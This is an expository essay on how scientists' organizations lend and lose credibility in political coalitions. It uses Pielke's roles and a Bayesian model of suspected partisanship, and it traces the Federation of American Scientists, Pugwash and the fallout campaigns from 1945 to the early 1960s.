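# Scientists' organizations in nuclear, climate and AI coalitions: what their authority adds and what it costs

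## How expert support helps a coalition and how it loses its force

Scientists' organizations speak on public questions in the name of scientists. The best-known ones date from the nuclear age. Veterans of the atomic bomb project set up the Federation of American Scientists in 1945, and the Pugwash Conferences began bringing Western and Soviet scientists together in 1957. Faculty and students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology started the Union of Concerned Scientists in 1969. These organizations and later ones took part in campaigns over nuclear weapons, nuclear power and climate change. Since about 2015, AI researchers have also issued public warnings about a technology they build themselves.

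Scientists have usually campaigned in or alongside a coalition, meaning separate groups with different aims and members that work together for a shared demand. For example, a church, a trade union and an environmental group may all want the same reactor closed, each for its own reasons. The scientists often serve as a credibility anchor, a group whose expert standing makes the coalition's claims believable to outsiders.

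### What a coalition wants from scientists

Churches can condemn a weapon as immoral without expert help, but they need scientists to measure its fallout. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974), a book on scientists in politics, describes a dispute over plutonium pollution around the Rocky Flats plant near Denver, which Dow Chemical operated. Critics of the plant relied on measurements by Edward Martell, a scientist who worked with a volunteer group, the Colorado Committee for Environmental Information. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the largest general scientific society in the United States, gave similar help to opponents of defoliation in Vietnam. It sent a commission there to study the army's herbicides, and Primack and von Hippel credit the commission's photographs with helping to end the program.

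Scientists also get a hearing where other campaigners may not. In *Disrupting Science*, a history of American scientists' activism, Moore (2007) recounts how they became government advisers in the mid-twentieth century on everything from the choice of weapons to the school curriculum. When the American Chemical Society finished a handbook on pollution in 1969, it distributed 21,000 copies to officials and the news media. The president's science adviser and leading members of Congress had encouraged the project but also cautioned the society against a bias toward the chemical industry, so even a welcome expert body had to show that it was not speaking for an interest.

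Such independence is scarce. Most American scientists, as Primack and von Hippel pointed out, worked in industry, where speaking out could end a career. Du Pont warned its retirees that it could cancel their pensions for activity "harmful to the interest of the company". University scientists had more freedom but depended on renewable grants, and a reputation for controversy could hurt their next application. During the Rocky Flats dispute, an Atomic Energy Commission official suggested to two members of the Colorado committee that he might raise their activities with the federal department that employed them and with the agency that funded Martell. Testimony is more persuasive when scientists risk their careers or funding to give it, and a coalition can lose that advantage if outsiders come to see its scientists as campaigners like any others.

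### Expertise, trustworthiness and political conduct

Credibility is how far an audience believes a source. It depends on the source's perceived expertise and perceived trustworthiness, meaning honesty and fairness, and a source can have a great deal of one and none of the other. *Reasoning about dissent* (Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch, 2019) illustrates both with an astrophysicist. Her expertise is tied to her subject, so she may be able to calculate the mass of a distant star but be no use as an economic forecaster. She may also be untrustworthy, for example by leaving out data that contradict her favorite theory.

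The public seems to rate scientists higher on expertise than on honesty. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found that 78% thought scientists qualified to do high-impact research, while 57% thought most scientists honest. Only 11% thought them dishonest; the rest mostly chose the middle of the scale, so the figures show more reserve than hostility. Fiske and Dupree (2014), in *Gaining trust as well as respect in communicating to motivated audiences*, found that American adults saw scientists, like lawyers and chief executives, as competent but cold. *How social evaluations shape trust in 45 types of scientists* found that perceived morality, on which scientists rate lower, is more strongly linked with trust when a scientist's subject is publicly contested.

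Perceived partisanship, the belief that a source takes positions because of its political side rather than the evidence, can reduce trust even when the belief is false. In the survey behind *They never appear on TV*, some respondents in South Africa and Germany suspected scientists who appear in the media of pushing government agendas.

Whether political work provokes it may depend on the kind of work. Advocacy is publicly recommending a policy through ordinary channels such as testimony, articles, reports and petitions. The physicists Hans Bethe and Richard Garwin were advocates when they argued against antiballistic missile systems in *Scientific American* in 1968. Activism is direct public action for political change, from marches to civil disobedience. The scientists who joined the March for Science rallies of 2017 were activists. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists'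 activism* (Thürmer, Braid and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that activism is more strongly associated with partisanship and moral urgency. The paper lists petitioning with marching, but signing a letter fits better under advocacy because it is a conventional way to ask for a policy.

### Pielke's four roles

In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. describes four roles scientists can choose between, and illustrates them with a visitor who asks a local where to eat. The *pure scientist* describes what makes a diet healthy and takes no interest in the decision. The *science arbiter* answers the visitor's factual questions, as a hotel concierge would. The *issue advocate* steers the visitor to a favorite restaurant. The *honest broker of policy alternatives* describes all the restaurants in town and leaves the choice to the visitor.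 The advocate tries to narrow the range of options, while the broker tries to clarify or widen it.

van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, had to turn two of the roles into actual prose for an experiment. Their arbiter text explains how paved gardens affect the climate of a city. The advocate text contains the same explanation, with additions such as "So my message to everyone is: get rid of those garden tiles!"

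In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a later summary of the framework, Pielke calls advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. But he objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who hides a political preference behind a claim to be reporting science. He contrasts a group deciding whether to shelter from a tornado, where facts about the storm more or less settle the matter, with a group deciding whether to permit abortion, where no amount of research will bring the sides together. Stealth advocates treat the second kind of question as if it were the first.

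The main objection is that real scientists cannot keep the roles apart, and Pielke concedes much of this. He doubts that the pure scientist exists outside a brief moment in graduate school, and he thinks one person can hardly act as arbiter or broker on a heated issue, since everyone has biases and nobody knows all the relevant facts. He would give those jobs to committees. A reviewer of his book in American Scientist (2008) took the objection further, arguing that new knowledge keeps changing which questions are about values and which are about facts. Burning carbon, for example, was a matter of lifestyle until climate research changed that. The reviewer added that collecting facts involves value judgments from the start, about what to study and how. If so, a committee of arbiters has the same problem as a single arbiter. The reviewer also denied that more options are always better, citing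 Britain's Warnock Commission, which in 1984 eased a bitter dispute over embryo research by proposing a 14-day limit.

The roles are still useful despite this objection. A person may take on three of them in one interview, but a listener can usually tell a sentence that reports a radiation dose from one that demands the closing of a plant. The objection does show that good intentions do not prevent stealth advocacy. Coalitions add another difficulty. A scientists' organization that joins a campaign for a particular treaty has already narrowed the options, so it cannot be the honest broker even if it is open about its position.

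Dotson (2022), in *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, proposes an alternative borrowed from the political scientist Charles Lindblom. A "thoughtful partisan" admits to serving a constituency and uses research to find measures that opponents could accept. Dotson's example is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty against ozone-depleting chemicals. Greenpeace had hired engineers to develop a refrigerant without these chemicals, and such substitutes made a ban easier for industry to accept.

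### What suspicion does to a warning

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives an idea of how much a doubtful motive costs. For a warning about some danger it reads:

P(danger | warning) = P(warning | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(warning)

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, and an honest expert warns 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not. In 100 such cases, the danger is real in 20, and the expert warns in 18 of them. The expert also raises 8 false alarms in the other 80. So 18 of the 26 warnings are correct, and a warning should raise the listener's belief from 20% to about 69%.

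An expert's warning loses force when listeners suspect that the expert would issue it regardless of the evidence, perhaps out of loyalty to a cause, even though the expert knows as much as before.

| Suspected chance that the expert would warn regardless | Warnings in 20 cases of real danger | Warnings in 80 cases without danger | Belief after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 50% | 19 | 44 | 30% |
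| 90% | 19.8 | 72.8 | 21% |

At 90% suspicion, the warning is almost worthless. Better science would not help much. Even if the honest expert never made a mistake, a listener with a 50% suspicion should be no more than 33% confident that the warning is true. Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, derive the general result that evidence from a partly reliable source can move a belief only so far, however strong the evidence is. They also tested whether people reason in roughly this way. They told 97 sixth-form students that a drug had shown no side effects in either one experiment or fifty, according to either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the difference was larger when *Science* was the source.

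An expert who would warn regardless of the evidence would never say that the danger is absent. When an expert suspected of this does say so, the listener should therefore believe it as fully as if it came from an honest expert. The listener's estimate of the danger should fall from 20% to below 3%, and the suspicion should disappear too. By this reasoning, a scientists' organization that occasionally tells its allies they are exaggerating makes its later warnings more credible.

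The example is simple because its one expert speaks only once. When an expert speaks repeatedly, listeners revise their opinion of the speaker as they go. *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (2019) describes how people who cannot check a claim judge its source by how well the claim fits what they already believe. With the numbers above, a single warning should raise a listener's suspicion of the expert from 50% to 79%, but only to 57% if the listener already thought the danger 80% likely. Audiences who share an expert's politics will often have thought the danger likely beforehand, and will probably be less suspicious to start with. One statement can therefore leave an expert's standing nearly intact among allies while ruining it among opponents.

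The number of experts behind a warning can also be misleading. If a second expert repeats the warning, and the listener suspects each expert independently with 50% probability, the listener's belief in it rises from 30% to 43%. If the listener thinks that either both experts are honest or both are serving the same cause, belief rises only to 31%, and a thousand more signatures would not raise it above 33%.

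Madsen and colleagues studied expert agreement and dissent by asking 100 participants to judge whether the British stock market would crash within six months. When one economist said he was certain of a crash, participants thought a crash more likely and the economist less reliable. A second economist who agreed restored some of the trust. A third who disagreed reduced both belief in the crash and trust in the earlier economists. Participants then learned that all the economists had studied at the same school, and where that school had a poor reputation, belief and trust fell again. The economists were invented and the subject was not very partisan, so the size of the effects may not carry over to reactors or the climate. Still, the results suggest that a coalition's opponents may gain a good deal from one dissenting scientist, even if he persuades nobody that he is right.

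### Three forms of organization

Professional societies were long reluctant to take up such work. Primack and von Hippel report that the societies' leaders feared political subjects would divide the members and discredit the objectivity of science. Individual researchers could volunteer, but they were busy and tended to leave their laboratories only after a crisis had begun. Scientists who wanted a steadier public voice therefore built separate organizations, which have usually taken one of three forms.

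A *membership lobby*, such as the early Federation of American Scientists, enrolls scientists who pay dues and choose officers to press legislators on their behalf. It can fairly claim to speak for its members, but it can take only positions they agree on. A *staffed advocacy group*, which the Union of Concerned Scientists grew into, pays analysts and campaigners largely from donations. It can follow a regulator's work for years, though critics can ask whether the donations depend on continued alarm. A *closed conference*, such as Pugwash, invites selected scientists to talk in private. Discretion gives it access to officials and adversaries, but it can say little in public when a coalition needs support.

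Moore doubts that scientists could organize politically without some loss. She compared three other American groups, founded between the early 1950s and the late 1960s, which ranged from pacifists who refused military research to radicals who disrupted scientific meetings. She argues that the groups helped weaken scientists' political authority by tying science to moral and political projects, even as scientific claims came to matter more in political debate. She also names other causes, including thalidomide, fallout and the growth of government regulation, and does not separate their effects from those of the organizing.

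## The atomic scientists' lobby and the Federation of American Scientists, 1945 to the 1970s

The Federation of American Scientists began as a membership lobby and won its most important legislative fight within a year. Its founders came from the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, and few had political experience. Some had tried to influence policy in secret. In June 1945 a group at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, warned the government that revealing the bomb without a plan for international control would start an arms race. The warning had little effect. In *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, a history thesis on the movement, Drueding (2004) argues that such failures, and the public silence of senior colleagues who advised the government, drove the younger scientists into politics.

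At Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb, about 500 scientists and engineers met on August 30, 1945, and formed an association. William Higinbotham, its first chairman, gave their message in three points in memoirs that his daughter published, which Schletter quotes in *Who was Willy Higinbotham?* There was no secret, because scientists anywhere could now work out how to make a bomb; there was no defense; and there must therefore be world control. The physicist Edward Teller would not accept the third point, which he considered political, not technical. Leo Szilard, the physicist who became the movement's most energetic lobbyist, replied that anyone who shouts "fire" in a crowded theater should also point out the exits. Teller was right that the slogan mixed a policy recommendation with technical judgments, but the scientists were hardly stealth advocates in Pielke's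 sense, because they openly called for world control.

### The May-Johnson bill

The War Department had asked the scientists to keep quiet, and in public they mostly did until October 3, 1945, when Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced the department's bill for controlling atomic energy. The bill would have given a part-time commission control of all atomic research and custody of ores, plants, patents and technical information. It would have allowed the commission's full-time administrator and deputy to be military officers.

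According to Drueding, the scientists objected most that the bill made no allowance for future international agreements and paid little attention to peaceful uses. Howard Curtis, a physicist at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, said a foreign scientist would conclude from it that the Americans "are getting ready to bomb us in a big way".

May at first allowed only one day of hearings, on October 9, and the witnesses favored the bill. Szilard and others went to Washington, met members of Congress and appealed to the public. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, May then agreed to a second day, October 18, when Szilard and the physicist Herbert Anderson testified against the bill.

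The government had its own experts, who were more famous than most of its critics. J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the four scientists on its advisory panel, signed a telegram endorsing the bill. Anderson wrote to Higinbotham that "these worthy men were duped". Opposition was strongest at Chicago and Oak Ridge, where the Army had kept scientists from discussing their work with one another. The dissenters had more direct experience than the panel of the secrecy that the bill would continue. At Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had allowed open discussion, his colleagues were more willing to trust his assurances.

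By the end of October, representatives of the main laboratories had gathered in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists. *Atomic Power*, a newspaper report from that November, said that more than 90% of 1,300 scientific workers on the bomb supported the federation. The founders soon changed "Atomic" to "American", which kept the initials and let in other scientists. The Truman administration began withdrawing its support for the bill in November, and by December it was dead in the Senate.

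### The McMahon bill and the Atomic Energy Act

Brien McMahon, a first-term senator from Connecticut, had meanwhile become chairman of a new Senate committee on atomic energy. He introduced a substitute bill on December 20. The scientists liked nearly all of it, but Congress changed it a good deal over the next seven months.

| | May-Johnson bill, October 1945 | McMahon bill, December 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, August 1946 |
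|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Part-time commission; administrator and deputy could be officers | Full-time civilian commission | Five full-time civilian commissioners, with a military liaison committee |
| Scientific information | Commission could ban release at the source | Open unless the commission restricted it | Restricted unless the commission released it |
| Heaviest penalty for leaks | 30 years in prison and a $300,000 fine | No more than under the Espionage Act | Death |
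| International agreements | No provision | Would override the law | Remained possible under the law |

In February 1946 news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that had passed on information about the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military commander, complained of "loose talk among irresponsible scientists". Letters to Congress in favor of the McMahon bill dwindled. In March Senator Arthur Vandenberg proposed an amendment to create a military board that could examine every matter before the civilian commission. Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, won the support of General Eisenhower, then the Army's chief of staff, for a narrower version. Hogness and Vandenberg rewrote the amendment to cover only military applications.

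The scientists had less success on secrecy. In April legislators renamed the "Dissemination of Information" section "Control of Information" and reversed its presumption of openness. The Federation's leaders decided to set aside their objections and get the bill passed. The Senate approved it on June 1, and the House followed on July 20 with 71 amendments. A conference committee then removed most of the important amendments, as Atomic Archive's *The McMahon Bill* notes, but kept the death penalty for deliberate leaks and wide powers for the FBI. Truman signed the Act on August 1.

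### The lobby and its allies

Time reported in early 1946 that the Federation's headquarters was a fifth-floor attic on K Street in Washington, that the young scientists were nearly broke and that nine out of ten had never voted. Higinbotham, by then the Federation's chairman, was working 70 hours a week. The local associations supplied telegrams, speakers and visitors to Congress. Scientists also gave McMahon's committee a course in elementary physics because they believed senators who understood the atom would make sensible laws about it.

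The Atomic Scientists of Chicago started the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in December 1945, with Eugene Rabinowitch as editor. It published articles on atomic policy and editorials supporting the movement, and its circulation reached about 16,000 within a year. Jeremy Stone, who later ran the Federation, told Spencer that the *Bulletin* was the movement's educational arm and the Federation its "action arm" (*Jeremy Stone (FAS), 1995*).

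The Federation helped set up the National Committee on Atomic Information in November 1945 to reach people who would never read a scientists' magazine. The committee's partners included the two rival labor federations, the Federal Council of Churches, the League of Women Voters and the National Council of Jewish Women (Kerwin, 2012, *National Committee on Atomic Information Records*). The scientists supplied speakers and explanations to these partners, which had members and meeting halls. By June 1946 the committee had sold 30,000 copies of its leaflet *Education for Survival*.

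The members used this material in different ways. The League of Women Voters wanted policy as well as information, and put civilian and international control at the top of its two-year agenda. The Congregational Church's youth division restaged the Senate hearings at a summer conference, and the American Association of University Women made atomic information the theme of its annual dinner. The committee had to stay educational to keep its tax exemption, so in its leaflet it urged readers to write to Congress but did not tell them which bill to support. The Federation's leaders considered the same tax status but turned it down because they wanted to lobby. Outside the committee, pacifists and world federalists wanted to limit national sovereignty, a much larger aim than civilian control of American laboratories.

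The scientists were wary of letting others use their name. They advised Metro-Goldwyn-Mayer on *The Beginning or the End*, a film about the bomb, but the Federation refused to endorse it because the studio had exaggerated or invented events. When Higinbotham spoke at meetings of left-wing groups, he took care to separate his views from theirs.

That caution led to a purge in July 1946. Daniel Melcher, the committee's director, had been planning a larger publicity campaign, and some in the Federation suspected that his writing followed the Communist "party line". According to an FBI informant's report, representatives of the Federation told the attorney general at a meeting that they feared a communist takeover. Two days later the committee dismissed Melcher, saying publicly that it needed a bigger name. Thirteen of its fourteen staff resigned. Drueding attributes the dismissal to doubts about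 Melcher's loyalty, and the timing makes that hard to dispute.

### How much the scientists caused

In 1948, a legal scholar quoted by the National WWII Museum called the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation. Briggle's encyclopedia entry, *Federation of American Scientists*, more cautiously describes the organization's influence as hard to assess.

The outcome had other causes too. Several senators wanted to take charge of the subject, and Vandenberg tried and failed to create a joint committee with the House before McMahon won a committee of his own. Many Americans shared a traditional dislike of military rule in peacetime, and the scientists appealed to it. By February 1946 even the secretary of war was testifying for civilian control, though without enthusiasm. The Senate passed the bill by voice vote months after the supportive letters had stopped, which suggests that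 the bill no longer depended on the scientists' campaign.

Their claim is much stronger for the autumn of 1945. The War Department wanted quick passage, the best-known physicists had endorsed its bill, and few people outside the laboratories understood what it would do. The scientists' protest won a second hearing and time for wider opposition to form. They also helped shape the substitute bill, because the physicist Edward Condon advised McMahon's committee. But they lost most of the argument over secrecy, the subject on which they had the most experience. The scientists seem to have been most effective where the public already favored civilian government, as they did, and least effective once openness seemed likely to help spies.

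### The failure of international control

Most of the scientists cared more about a world agreement than about the domestic law, and for a time the government seemed to agree. In March 1946 a State Department committee under Dean Acheson endorsed a plan from an advisory board headed by David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its dominant figure. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have given an international authority control of atomic energy from the mines to the power plants. Higinbotham later said that the scientists "clasped the new bible in our hands" and went out to ring doorbells.

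One part of the plan rested on weak evidence. Its designers hoped to "denature" nuclear fuel by adding contaminants that would leave it fit for power stations but useless for bombs. Many scientists doubted this would work, and a technical committee that included Oppenheimer warned against relying on denaturing for even a year's delay unless inspectors could be reasonably sure that nobody had built plants to reverse it. The movement still promoted the report widely. The scientists had reason to think the plan was the best available, but they were campaigning for a technical claim that many of them would probably have questioned in a scientific discussion.

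Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch insisted that no country should be able to veto enforcement. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, refused to give up the veto and proposed a pledge to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks within three months. Higinbotham wrote in his journal that news of Baruch's appointment had made him "quite sick", but the Federation said nothing in public. It kept campaigning for the original report and left the negotiating to Oppenheimer, who turned out to have too little influence.

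In September a scientific committee with members from both sides found no technical barrier to effective control. The two delegations accepted its report but still disagreed about vetoes, inspection and who should disarm first, and the talks ended in deadlock in 1948. This contradicted the scientists' assumption that anyone who learned the facts would reach their conclusions. American voters also had no way to press Stalin as they could press Congress for a civilian commission.

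### The dispute over fear

Much of the movement's publicity was meant to frighten people. In the scientists' book *One World or None* (1946), which sold nearly 100,000 copies, the physicist Philip Morrison imagined an atomic attack on New York. He had seen the ruins of Hiroshima but thought Americans would understand the danger better if he set the attack in streets they knew. A short film of the same name showed circles of crosses on a map of Chicago to represent the dead. In May 1946 Einstein headed a new fundraising body, the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists. Its first telegram warned of "unparalleled catastrophe", and the appeal raised nearly $100,000.

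The scientists could answer that the danger was real. In the same book, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated that any industrial country could build a bomb in about six years, while Groves was telling the public that the Soviet Union would need fifteen. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, sooner than either estimate but closer to the scientists'.

Critics accepted much of the physics but disputed the scientists' competence to say what should follow from it. The commentator Elmer Davis, reviewing the book, found the scientists convincing in their own field but complained of their "terrifying unawareness of politics". Arthur Compton, who had testified against the May-Johnson bill's security provisions, wanted scientists to make political statements explicitly as citizens. Oppenheimer told Higinbotham in May 1947 that scientists should stop acting as "prophets of doom coming out of the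 desert" and offer specialized advice. He was objecting partly to their tone, but he was also suggesting a smaller role for them, much like the one he already had.

The bomb tests at Bikini in July 1946 exposed two weaknesses in the method. The first explosion immediately sank only two of 73 target ships, and newspapers concluded that the scientists had exaggerated. Later reports of worse damage did not change that impression. The tests also showed that fear could support opposite policies. A presidential commission concluded from them that the world must abolish war, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff called for large-scale nuclear research.

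By 1948 some of the scientists had come to agree with Compton. Four members of the Association of Scientists for Atomic Education, which the Federation had set up to receive tax-deductible gifts, proposed sorting the association's public statements into scientific facts, disputed matters and individual opinions. They wanted the last two clearly labeled, with no implication that the association endorsed them. This would have met Teller's objection of 1945, but it would have left the association with little to say about what governments should do.

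### Loyalty investigations and decline

Opponents attacked the atomic scientists' loyalty but rarely questioned their understanding of the bomb. Expertise made the charge more damaging, because a disloyal physicist had more secrets to give away. In July 1946 Representative J. Parnell Thomas tried to stop the McMahon bill by citing "subversive activities" among the scientists at Oak Ridge. His evidence included their support for civilian control and their correspondence with people abroad.

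Condon became the best-known target. In March 1948 the House Un-American Activities Committee, under Thomas, called him "one of the weakest links in our atomic security". Scientific societies came to his defense, and he received his clearance in July, but suspicion later drove him out of government and then out of industry. Less famous scientists had less protection. The computer pioneer John Mauchly lost his clearance in 1950 after someone claimed to have seen his name on a petition for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress had already enacted.

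The Federation was under surveillance too. The Navy sent one of its scientists, apparently against his wishes, to join a local chapter and report on it. Willard Libby, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked the FBI whether the attorney general had considered adding the Federation to his list of subversive organizations. The bureau had investigated the Federation and had not found it communist-dominated, according to files described in the Federation's *The Early FAS and the FBI*.

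Besides repression, lack of money and disagreement over goals contributed to the Federation's decline. By September 1946, before most of the loyalty cases, it owed $10,000, although it had spent only about $23,000 between January and August. Einstein's committee had money but could not give it to a lobby without losing its tax exemption. The United Nations deadlock then left the movement without its main goal, and members disagreed about what should replace it. Einstein's committee stopped raising funds in June 1948, and the National Committee on Atomic Information dissolved that year. Many scientists returned to their laboratories, and others became government advisers.

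The Federation turned to defending scientists' rights, a much narrower task than preventing an arms race. Its *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) covered a Senate measure requiring FBI investigations of students and researchers on Atomic Energy Commission fellowships. In 1951 the newsletter reported that the State Department had refused a visa to Ernst Chain, who shared a Nobel Prize for penicillin. When Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, the Federation issued two statements on fairer security procedures (Aftergood, *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*, 2006). This work was useful, and the government eventually adopted many of the Federation's recommendations on clearances.

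*Nuclear Protest Movements* estimates that membership peaked at about 3,000. Membership was still nearly 2,500 in 1948 but fell to 1,000 by 1970. The number of local chapters fell from about thirty in the 1950s to two.

### Revival under Jeremy Stone

Jeremy Stone, a mathematician who specialized in arms control, took over the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) in 1970. He later wrote in *Revitalizing and Leading FAS* that the organization had a budget of $7,000 a year and was "very near death". An obituary in the Valley News described him as its first full-time employee in more than 20 years, and he was the only one for his first five years.

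Stone disbanded the chapter system. The two surviving chapters became independent, and the one in Boston, which already called itself the Union of Concerned Scientists, later challenged the government over reactor safety. Stone wrote a monthly newsletter, recruited members by mail and in person, and used a list of eminent sponsors to show that the Federation still had scientific support. The Federation remained registered to lobby. According to Briggle, its membership grew by 450% between 1970 and 1974, which would put it at about 5,500 if Stone's starting figure is right. Stone argued for limits on antiballistic missiles, promoted scientific exchanges with China and defended the Soviet physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov.

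The revival turned the Federation into a staffed advocacy group with less claim than before to speak for scientists as a body. In 1946 it had spoken for working scientists who met in their own laboratories and argued over its positions. Under Stone, one employee in Washington did most of the work and relied on famous names for authority. By the mid-1980s the Federation depended more on journalists, policy analysts and other professional staff than on well-known scientists. In 2004 dues brought in $125,000 of a budget of about $3 million, and most of the rest came from foundations and government grants. Its work in 2025 and 2026 has included tracking whether American nuclear weapons have returned to the RAF Lakenheath air base in England and studying how AI alters other global risks.

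## Pugwash, the fallout petition and the arms treaties, 1955 to 1972

While the Federation of American Scientists was losing members, a weapons test drew other scientists into nuclear politics. On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini with the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Fallout, the radioactive debris that drifts down after an explosion, sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and one of them died. About half the radioactivity rose into the stratosphere and came down around the world over several years. Some scientists who wanted to end the tests talked privately with Soviet colleagues and government advisers, while others took their evidence to the public.

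### The Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the first meeting

The private effort began in London on July 9, 1955, when the philosopher Bertrand Russell publicly read out a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed shortly before his death. Its eleven signers, nine of them Nobel laureates, warned that the hydrogen bomb put the future of the human race in doubt, and called on scientists to "assemble in conference". Russell had worked closely on it with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist, but he insisted that the conference had to look politically neutral, according to *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018).

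The organizers planned to meet in New Delhi until the Suez crisis of 1956 disrupted travel. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railroad magnate, who paid for them to meet at his lodge in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, in July 1957. The official list had 22 participants from ten countries. Eric Burhop, a left-wing Australian physicist, also attended, but the organizers left him off the list to make the meeting look more moderate.

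Pugwash participants came as individuals and did not speak for governments or organizations. They talked in private, although each conference ended with a published statement. Privacy let a government adviser try out an idea without committing his government to it. A small Continuing Committee controlled the invitations and could choose people whom officials at home would listen to. Its secretary was Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had left the Manhattan Project.

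Soviet participants were hardly independent. Using Soviet archives, Lüscher (2020) describes in *Party, Peers, Publicity* how the Communist Party controlled the choice of delegates, gave them directives and read their reports. After a conference in Moscow in 1960, Pugwash's public statement called the discussions "cordial and constructive". The Soviet delegation told its superiors that it had argued with the Americans from the start and kept to the party line. Because the organizers needed to show harmony and the delegates loyalty, neither account reliably records what people said.

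Party control also gave the Soviet delegates access to the party leadership, which let them pass on foreign scientists' arguments. In 1959 Alexander Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, sent the party's Central Committee a paper by Leo Szilard that defended a "balance of terror", an idea at odds with Soviet policy. Topchiev described the paper unfavorably and advised against publishing it in the Soviet press.

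### Cyrus Eaton and the charge of being a communist front

Eaton gave Pugwash administrative help as well as money. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) describes how his office staff processed nearly 1,000 pages of material at the second conference and mailed a questionnaire to 35,000 scientists. Rotblat admitted that a 1959 conference held without their help had been poorly organized.

But Eaton also had political views and liked publicity. He compared the FBI to the Gestapo on American television in 1958, and the next year he urged the Continuing Committee to endorse a Soviet proposal for universal disarmament. Eugene Rabinowitch, the editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the leading American in Pugwash, replied that the conferences could bring scientists together only if they avoided statements that seemed to favor one side. In 1960 Eaton accepted the Lenin Peace Prize,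 and that September a news agency quoted him as calling the conferences his own. Rabinowitch and two American colleagues then announced in the *Bulletin* that Eaton had neither started the conferences nor decided their content, and that he would attend future ones only as a guest.

Sachse attributes the break largely to the American members' fear for their reputations at home. Soviet members of the committee thought the Americans were exaggerating the problem. The break cost the American group money. According to the *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, the group estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, but it usually managed on about half that. By 1967 its fundraisers were asking Eaton for $10,000.

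The accusations continued after the conferences distanced themselves from Eaton. In May 1961 Senator Thomas Dodd of the Internal Security Subcommittee issued a report that portrayed the conferences as tools of Soviet propaganda and the Americans who attended as dupes. Rubinson (2020) finds in *American Scientists in "Communist Conclaves"* that the report did little damage at first, because President Kennedy's administration valued scientific advice. Lyndon Johnson was more cautious. In 1964 his national security adviser declined to send the conference a presidential greeting, and a State Department official privately cited criticism in Congress.

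The leaders' main defense was their choice of participants. *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* (Kraft and Sachse, 2020) reports that the leaders tried to invite Western scientists from both left and right, including some with government connections, and used the word "peace" carefully because many in the West associated it with Soviet propaganda. This reassured officials more than determined critics, who could answer that a real front would also want respectable guests. Government connections also provoked the opposite suspicion, and Rubinson found that the American group spent more time discussing the charge that it was a CIA puppet.

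Pugwash could not claim to speak for scientists in general. When only 20% of Western scientists returned a questionnaire, Rotblat wrote again to the British scientists to ask why. Of those who answered, 48% favored Pugwash, 27% opposed it and 25% were indifferent. Some 17.5% said they had ignored the first questionnaire because they wanted nothing to do with politics.

### Pauling's petition and the St. Louis teeth

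The chemist Linus Pauling, who had signed the manifesto, sought as many names as he could get. After a speech in St. Louis in May 1957, he drafted a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, with help from the biologist Barry Commoner and the physicist Edward Condon, whom Congress had attacked in 1948. Pauling presented the petition to the United Nations in January 1958 with the signatures of 9,235 scientists. Others signed later, so many histories give a total of more than 11,000.

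Dodd's subcommittee summoned Pauling in June 1960 and demanded the names of the people who had helped him collect the signatures. Pauling refused because he feared reprisals against them. He refused again in October, and the subcommittee did not cite him for contempt. The question was shrewd, because the number of signatures would mean much less if one hidden organization had recruited all the signers, but Dodd never showed that one had.

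Pauling also sued the government and picketed the White House the day before attending a dinner for Nobel laureates there. Commoner took a quieter approach, helping to found the St. Louis Committee for Nuclear Information, one of the groups Moore compared, in 1958. The committee published facts about fallout and took no position on a test ban. Rubinson writes that it stayed neutral to avoid the treatment Pauling had received.

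The committee's best-known project measured strontium-90 in children's teeth. Strontium-90 is radioactive and behaves chemically like calcium, so when it fell on pasture, it passed through cows' milk into children's growing bones and teeth. Families sent in thousands of baby teeth, and the first published results, in 1961, showed that strontium-90 had risen as testing increased. In Pielke's terms the committee was acting as a science arbiter, but it was less neutral than it looked because the question it chose was bound to alarm parents.

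The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, known as SANE, used such findings to demand a test ban. Its founders in 1957 included the magazine editor Norman Cousins and the Quaker leader Clarence Pickett. Most of its leaders were not scientists and depended on scientists for evidence. In a 1963 newspaper advertisement, dentists working with SANE told parents, "Your children's teeth contain Strontium-90." In 1960, Dodd also accused SANE of harboring communists. It responded by barring them from membership, and some supporters left in protest.

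### The dispute over small doses

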